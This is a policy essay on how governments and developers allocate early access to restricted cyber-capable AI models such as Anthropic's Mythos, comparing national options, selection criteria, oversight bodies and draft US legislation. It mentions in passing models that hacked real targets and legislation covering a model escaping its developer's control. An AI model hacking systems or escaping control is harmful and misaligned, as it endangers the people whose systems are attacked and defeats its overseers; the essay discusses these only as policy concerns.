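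The EU has more legal power over AI developers than most governments, but this helped it little. Its AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. That power is hard to use against a developer that has not put the model on the European market, and a company that dislikes such demands can launch there later. The Commission therefore had to negotiate. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the Commission's July action plan as mostly recommendations, and as relying on negotiated access to models such as Mythos.

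Britain regained its access about six weeks after missing out on Mythos 5.1, while the EU took much longer to obtain Mythos 5. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had three years of experience to offer, and developers use its tests to improve their safeguards. It was also asking to resume an existing arrangement, which is easier than starting one. The comparison suggests that a government with skilled testers can offer developers something useful in return for access, though it doesn't show that the EU negotiated badly.

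### Companies, alliances and banks

Most organisations abroad that have used Anthropic's restricted models got access as companies or non-profits, without a government negotiating for them. Anthropic chose these organisations because their code is important, and it intends to extend Glasswing to more countries.

This method favours countries with large suppliers. South Korea has Samsung, which joined in June, and Anthropic has also opened an office in Seoul and announced partnerships with Korean AI organisations. But a country that imports most of its software has few organisations that would pass Anthropic's test, and a foreign supplier like Samsung has no particular reason to examine software that the country's government wrote for itself, such as Peru's tax system.

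NATO also joined Glasswing in June. In principle, it can search the software that its members' forces share and send the results to all 32 members, including those too small to run such a search themselves. The shutdown still affected NATO, which had to wait behind American organisations even though the United States is a member.

Governments can also share the work of testing. According to AISI, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety and security on 30 June, the day the United States lifted its export controls. AISI publishes many of its tools, which makes it easier for a partner such as Germany to learn its methods and build its own ranges. The partner can then test any model it obtains. Sharing results for an unreleased model is more delicate, because the developer gave AISI access in confidence.

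Banks have an advantage over hospitals here because their regulators already organise realistic test attacks on them. The Bank of England runs a testing scheme, CBEST, and EU law requires the most important financial firms to undergo similar tests at least every three years. These schemes could help banks benefit from an AI model, although they don't supply one. A testing firm with Anthropic's Red Team Access could examine several banks under a regulator's supervision, and each bank would receive only the finished report. The regulator could then warn other banks about a common weakness without naming the bank where the testers found it.

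Such an arrangement would still depend on the testing firm's access. The American exemption of 26 June allowed a French engineer to use Mythos 5 at an approved American bank but not at a French one. A European regulator that relied on a single model for its tests would have had to suspend them.

### Reactions to the June directive

The directive showed foreign customers of American developers that they could lose access within hours. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls the later request to limit GPT-5.6 the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. Foreign users now also had to plan for the possibility that they might never get access to a new model.

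Much of the discussion in Europe was about dependence on American technology. Euronews presented the July action plan as evidence that the EU relies on it, and Kelly's report on Mythos 5.1 shows the same concern in Britain. Euronews returned to the subject in September with *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

Some governments were already paying for alternatives. In 2025 South Korea selected five teams, most of them led by large companies, to build Korean foundation models, and India chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build an Indian one. France has Mistral, which releases the weights of many of its models. These projects began for other reasons, including local languages and industrial policy, but the shutdown gave their supporters a simple example of the risk of relying on foreign models.

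The risk of a shutdown is a better reason to have a fallback than to try to match the United States. A national model that can read code and suggest patches would let a security team keep working during a shutdown. It would not replace Mythos for finding the most difficult flaws unless it came close to the best American models, which takes far more computing power and expertise than most countries have.

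American officials can reply that an early release abroad might help adversaries. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, partly supported this worry when he told the *Guardian* that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. But if he is right, excluding allies offers limited protection, because a hostile intelligence service can steal the model from the developer while an allied power company goes without it. It makes more sense to exclude a particular foreign recipient with weak security than to exclude every recipient outside the United States.

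### China's position

China is in a different position from Britain or the EU because it has leading developers of its own. American companies had largely excluded Chinese users before these models existed. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms from countries it does not support, including China. Chinese defenders therefore have no legitimate way to use Mythos, although they can install the patches it leads to.

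Chinese developers have mostly taken the opposite approach to access. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which gave foreign governments a model comparable to Mythos 5 that the US government cannot switch off. Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3, so at least one Chinese company accepts part of the argument for staged access. Neither company can distinguish legitimate users, such as an Indonesian hospital, from ransomware gangs once they have downloaded the weights.

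The Chinese government gets early information about flaws by another route. Since September 2021, its rules have required companies that make network products to report newly discovered flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. After an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found the Log4j flaw that year and told the software's American maintainers, the ministry suspended a partnership with the division for not promptly reporting the flaw to the government.

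This complicates coordinated disclosure. Suppose an American model finds a flaw in an open-source library that a Chinese company builds into its routers. If the finder warns the company, the Chinese state may learn of the flaw well before users have a patch, but withholding the warning leaves router owners exposed for longer, including those outside China. A sensible compromise is to tell the company shortly before publication, though this gives it less time to prepare an update.

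### What can a country without a leading developer do?

A country of ten million people might have a small cybersecurity agency, no advanced AI developer, and hospitals that all use a records system written by a local company. Such a country has five main options.

| Option | What the country gets | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral access | The model itself, perhaps before release | The developer, Washington's consent and skilled local staff |
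| A share in an allied scheme | Test results, warnings and some searches of shared software | Partners that have access and permission to pass results on |
| Findings without the model | Reports and patches for flaws that others discover | Somebody abroad choosing to search the right code |
| Open-weight models | A tool that nobody can withdraw, even for secret systems | Rented or owned hardware, and a wait of several months |
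| Domestic development | Full control over the model and who uses it | Very large sums, advanced chips and scarce researchers |

Bilateral access is the most useful option in the short term, because the agency could search the records system for flaws before criminals have a comparable model, but it is also the easiest to lose. A government can reduce that risk by agreeing terms with more than one developer, as the NSA does, though a request from Washington could affect all the American developers at once. The country may not need a formal agreement, because the local software company could apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2 without its government's help.

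An allied scheme costs less and needs fewer specialists. The country would learn from AISI or ENISA how dangerous a new model is, and could tell its hospitals to install patches faster. Its allies would be unlikely to search the records system for flaws, since they don't use it. The country would have a similar problem if it received findings without the model. Anthropic and Glasswing's members will help to fix the Linux servers the system runs on, but the flaws in the local company's own code will remain.

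The local company could ask a security firm with approved access to examine that code. This may be the best arrangement for many small countries, because a single contract could cover their most important local programs and they would not have to run a model themselves. The government would have to pay for the repairs as well as the search, or the flaws found would remain unpatched.

Open-weight models can be used without anyone's permission. The agency could run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own computers, keep patients' data in the country and continue through any future shutdown. Judging by AISI's tests, the computing cost is manageable. But criminals can download the model on the same day, so the country gets no head start and has to find and fix its flaws while attackers are looking for them too. It should also test a foreign model before letting it work on sensitive networks.

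In theory, a country gains the most independence by developing its own model. But for this country, a national model would probably be weaker than an open-weight model it could adapt for a small fraction of the cost. The case for building one is stronger for a group such as the EU, which has the money and developers to make a serious attempt and would gain a better bargaining position even if its model remained some months behind.

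The choice also depends on when the country expects to need the model. Staff who have practised on an open-weight model can put a stronger one to use within days of getting access, but an agency that waits for Mythos before hiring anyone may spend its period of early access learning how to use the model.

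## Who should choose the early users, and by what rule?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose most of the early users of their strongest cyber models, and US officials influence some of those choices using unpublished criteria. Reformers want to change who decides, the rule for deciding, or both. The rule matters because criteria that all sound sensible can rank the same applicants very differently.

### Six possible criteria

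One criterion is how many people an attack on the applicant would harm. Anthropic used it to choose Glasswing's new members in June. Applicants can easily inflate the estimate by counting their customers' customers. The criterion also ignores how severely each person is harmed, so a day without email counts the same as a day without electricity.

A rule that gives early access to those who control widely used code is easier to check, because public records show which programs depend on a given library. It also includes the people who can remove a flaw for everyone at once. But it leaves out power companies and other operators that run software written by somebody else.

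Whether early access does any good depends largely on the applicant's ability to fix the flaws it finds. Overloaded volunteers struggle to do this, but money could speed up their repairs, so their difficulty may be a reason to pay for another maintainer rather than to refuse access.

An applicant's own security matters because an intruder could steal its account or its list of unpatched flaws. Security works better as a minimum standard than as a way to rank applicants, since extra security adds little once an applicant is safe enough. If an applicant falls short, the developer can still help by running the search for flaws itself and sending the applicant the results.

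Choosing early users by nationality makes it easier for a government to enforce its rules against whoever receives the model. But nationality is a poor guide to how careful or important an applicant is, and a company's staff may be of other nationalities, as the June shutdown showed.

Ability to pay is rarely an official criterion, but price can still exclude people. A search that used a billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens would cost $37,500 at Mythos Preview's price. Apple could easily afford that, but it is probably more than many volunteer projects receive in a year. Anthropic's $100 million in credits would cover about 2,700 such searches.

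### Four applicants, two rules

Suppose a cloud provider, a volunteer cryptography project, a rural hospital and a foreign power grid all apply for early access to the same model. The scores below are illustrative and run from 0 to 5.

| | Cloud provider | Cryptography project | Rural hospital | Foreign power grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed by an attack | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Control over widely used code | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
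| Ability to fix flaws | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Security of its own systems | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ability to pay | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A "readiness" rule adds an applicant's scores for security, payment and fixing flaws. An "unmet need" rule adds the score for harm to the score for control over code, then adds 5 minus the payment score, because an applicant that can't pay will probably go without the model otherwise.

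| Place | Readiness | Unmet need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud provider (15) | Cryptography project (15) |
| 2 | Foreign power grid (10) | Cloud provider (10) |
| 3 | Cryptography project (5) | Foreign power grid (6) |
| 4 | Rural hospital (3) | Rural hospital (5) |

The volunteers rise from third place to first. Doubling the weight on harm doesn't change the order under the second rule. A minimum security score of 3, however, would remove the volunteers and the hospital from both lists. The developer would then have to either run its own scan of the cryptography library or let the volunteers use the model on a secure service. If American applicants went first, the power grid would fall to last place under both rules.

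The hospital ranks last whichever rule the developer uses, and no reasonable weighting is likely to change that while early-access places are scarce. Hospitals therefore need patches and outside testing more than they need a fairer ranking.

### Who could decide?

| | Expertise | Conflicts of interest | Speed | Accountability | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best | Sells to applicants and competes with some | Days or weeks | To customers and shareholders | Can refuse anyone |
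| Security agency | Knows foreign hackers best | May want to exploit flaws | Fast if it has the staff | Mostly behind closed doors | Strong in emergencies, limited under the voluntary framework |
| Civilian agency | Knows testing and infrastructure, but lacks staff | Political pressure | Weeks or months | To Congress, courts and the public | Whatever Congress grants |
| Independent body | Depends on whom it hires | Depends on who pays | Slow to set up | To its board and funders | None without a law or contracts |

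Developers can choose early users quickly and already have the technical staff to do it. The main objection to letting them choose is that they have commercial interests. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all, given that Anthropic was winning the commercial race while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules for everyone. Early access raises a similar problem. Amazon was a founding member of Glasswing, and it also invests in Anthropic and supplies it. Amazon runs so much of the internet that it would qualify under almost any rule, but a smaller rival that Anthropic turned down could reasonably wonder whether those ties mattered.

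A security agency such as the NSA knows which foreign hackers are active and what they are attacking. That knowledge helps in deciding which of two power companies should get early access, but the NSA's interest in exploiting flaws makes it poorly suited to make the final decision alone.

A civilian agency has fewer conflicts and has to explain more of what it does. OpenAI has proposed making a stronger CAISI the government's main evaluator of advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the duties listed in OpenAI's blueprint are really a sequence, and that some depend on steps OpenAI doesn't mention. For example, CAISI would need enough staff and reliable tests before it could take on much larger duties. Civilian control also doesn't guarantee openness. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, issued the June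 directive against Anthropic without publishing its evidence.

An independent body could be free of both commercial and intelligence interests, but someone has to set it up, fund it and give it authority over models it doesn't own. A two-month review of applicants would also use up 40% of a five-month lead.

Dividing the work makes sense. A civilian agency could write and publish the criteria, with advice from the NSA on threats. Developers could apply the criteria within days, and an independent body could hear appeals and check a sample of the decisions.

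### Outside assessors and published criteria

Mingyan Liu proposes reforms to Executive Order 14409 in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Liu also objects that there are no public criteria for trusted partners.

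Under the first part of the plan, the Pentagon would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Universities, nonprofits and companies run these centres under long-term arrangements with a federal agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42 of them. Liu names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center;
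- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing;
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory;
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already handles reports for Gold Eagle.

The assessors would check the evidence, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The FedRAMP process for cloud services works similarly. Liu accepts that another step takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

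The second part would change early access more directly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, would publish "function-based" criteria for trusted partners after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA. These criteria would presumably depend on what an organisation does for others. For example, one criterion might cover anyone who maintains an encryption library used in critical infrastructure, which would let volunteers qualify alongside Microsoft. Rejected applicants could at least see which criterion they had failed.

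The plan's weak point is the assessors' independence from the NSA. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. But all four work for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing. They could catch technical errors, but they would find it harder to challenge an NSA decision that served the agency's own interests.

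Another Federation of American Scientists proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, could help with this. It describes a new research centre under the Commerce Department that would evaluate models and recruit from the same pool of experts as industry. No intelligence agency would sponsor the centre, but setting it up would take longer than hiring an existing one.

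### A body outside both government and the companies

In April Anthropic suggested that an independent third-party body could eventually run projects like Glasswing. Such a body could choose early users for several developers. A power company would then apply once instead of facing separate reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the body could ask two members not to scan the same library. It could also admit foreign organisations on equal terms, unless a government intervened.

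OpenAI's objection to deciding centrally who gets access would also apply to a single independent gatekeeper. One mistaken refusal could shut a defender out of every restricted model, whereas today the defender can try another company. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger.

Funding is also a problem, because if Glasswing's founding members paid for the body, they might end up deciding whether their competitors got access. It would be safer to charge all developers fees that are set in advance and not tied to particular decisions. Even then, the body would have only the powers that developers gave it by contract, and an export-control order like the one in June would override its choices.

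So far Anthropic has gone in a different direction, bringing Glasswing's members into its own Cyber Verification Program in October.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations to governments on testing, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework would require independent safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would also let the government block or delay a model that posed a catastrophic risk.

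On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

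Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the developers' models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

The draft deals with testing and release, so developers would apparently keep choosing their early users. It would mainly protect early access from sudden government orders. Had it been in force in June, the Commerce Department would have had to prove in court that a narrow bypass of Fable 5 created an imminent risk of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. The department would probably have failed, and defenders would have kept Mythos 5. Officials would also have less power to press a developer over its list of partners, because they could no longer threaten to shut down its models by letter.

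Anthropic's draft bill angered supporters of stronger regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not from leaving it available. The bill would also override some state AI laws and stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

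An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

Bullock's objection is convincing, because a bad evaluator that charges little could do well under such a system. The case against court review is weaker. After the June shutdown, it is reasonable to want a judge to examine the government's evidence before defenders lose a tool. But the draft would make that review one-sided, and its requirement of imminent risk suits closed models much better than open ones. A developer can switch off a closed model when an attack seems close, but nobody can recall published weights,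 so a court would need to act on an open model before the danger was imminent.

### Amodei's November plan

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) proposed considerably stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of development. Amodei opposes a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

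Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains how the principles would work. Developers would assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, rather than waiting until they wanted to sell it. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would test it for cyber abilities and other dangers. The government could block a training run or a release through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, much as bank examiners do.

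Under this proposal, the government would license outside testers, which answers Bullock's main complaint about the October draft. The proposal also reverses the draft's approach to state laws. Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could set stricter rules (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

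Under this plan, the government would learn about a cyber-capable model months before the 30-day period in the executive order begins, leaving more time to choose partners and warn operators. Embedded evaluators could also check whether a developer followed its own rules when it accepted one security company and rejected another, which no outsider can do today. But the five principles don't include a rule for choosing early users, so Congress would still have to write one.

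Developers could still give a new model to defenders under the speed limit, because it restricts only research on future models. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to improve the next one, while Parekh notes that Anthropic's own trial version lasts only 14 days. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve its alignment. Protecting the weights matters for early access too, because a stolen model would end the defenders' lead.

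Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports his position on state laws and legal liability but considers Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate". Yet the plan already conflicts with the White House's refusal to require licences for AI. Parekh describes the power to block training as close to a licence to train. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on AI capability on the same day but named no role for government.

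### Bills before Congress

The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would also require outside evaluators to examine developers' models and practices for catastrophic risks, but it includes standards and licensing for the evaluators. Hashim considers it stronger overall but prefers the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Like the draft, the act would override state laws on frontier AI, including those in California and New York, which conflicts with Amodei's November position.

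Several other proposals have limited relevance to cyber defenders. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which is mainly about discrimination but would also require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The service also mentions a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that covers security testing and transparency. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) describes an "AI Kill Switch Act" proposed after models hacked real targets. A power to shut down dangerous models would not help defenders get access to the ones they need, and without safeguards it could cause another disruption like the one in June.

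Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar has been working on a safety bill with Republican Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quoted sources in September who thought it was the only bill with a chance before 2027. Anthropic was calling for federal law, but disagreements with the company had put this bill on hold by late October, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026).

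Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but any bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. An investigation may come sooner than a law. Before the election, House Democrats were preparing for a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Such a committee could demand the secret framework, the names of the trusted partners and the reasons for choosing them.

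### Would published criteria help attackers?

A dishonest applicant can read the conditions that Anthropic publishes and prepare a convincing application. But some of the required evidence, such as a client reference, takes effort to fake, and monitoring continues after approval. The way Anthropic and OpenAI run their programmes suggests that secrecy is not essential to vetting.

The case for hiding partners' names is stronger, because a thief could use a published list to find companies that have the model and may also have reports of unpatched flaws. The government could publish the criteria, the number of partners from each industry and the reasons for rejection, while keeping some names private until the early access period ended. Congress could see the full list in the meantime.

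Published criteria can still be unfair. For example, requiring applicants to have a large security department would be clear but would exclude every volunteer. The Federation's focus on function is therefore as important as its call for openness.

### Voluntary or compulsory?

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". The White House was considering making the accord binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

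Voluntary schemes can start quickly and change as models improve, which is valuable when capabilities double within months. They work less well if a developer has a commercial reason to refuse, or if it agrees only because it fears punishment. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave up control over the choice of some of their early users, although no law on early access required it. A compulsory system with clear limits and a right of appeal could leave developers freer than a voluntary one backed by unpredictable threats.

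Compulsory rules would still miss some models. The thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would cover the largest American companies, but not a small firm that adapted an open-weight model for hacking. American law would also be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights from China.

A duty to test a model doesn't require the developer to share it with defenders. To guarantee defenders a head start, Congress would also have to require a minimum period of early access for partners. Two weeks would match the average time taken to repair the more serious flaws that Mythos Preview found, and a longer period would allow some time to install the fixes. Congress would need an exception for models no more capable than those attackers already have, since postponing their release would only delay access for defenders who aren't partners.

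### Do large firms gain an unfair advantage?

Large firms clearly gain something, since early access lets a security company improve its products before its competitors do.

Some of the commercial advantage of early access is a side effect of protecting the public. When Microsoft uses a restricted model to fix Windows, its customers become safer, and no competitor could have written the patch. But when a security company uses the model to build a new product, early access works partly as a commercial subsidy. The company's customers may benefit, but so might the customers of an equally skilled rival if that rival had access.

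A selection rule could let a company use the model early to repair its own code, but not to sell new services based on it until qualified competitors had access on the same terms. The rule could also require partners to promptly report any flaws they found in other people's software, so that smaller organisations shared the benefit. The boundary between repairing code and selling services would be hard to police, because a security company's own code is often the product it sells. Embedded evaluators or an outside auditor could review unclear cases.

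A developer can treat competitors equally without admitting them all at once. If Glasswing had room for only two security vendors, Anthropic could have chosen them by published criteria and set a fixed date for admitting the next group. The chosen vendors would still have had a head start, but their rivals would have known how long it would last and how to qualify.
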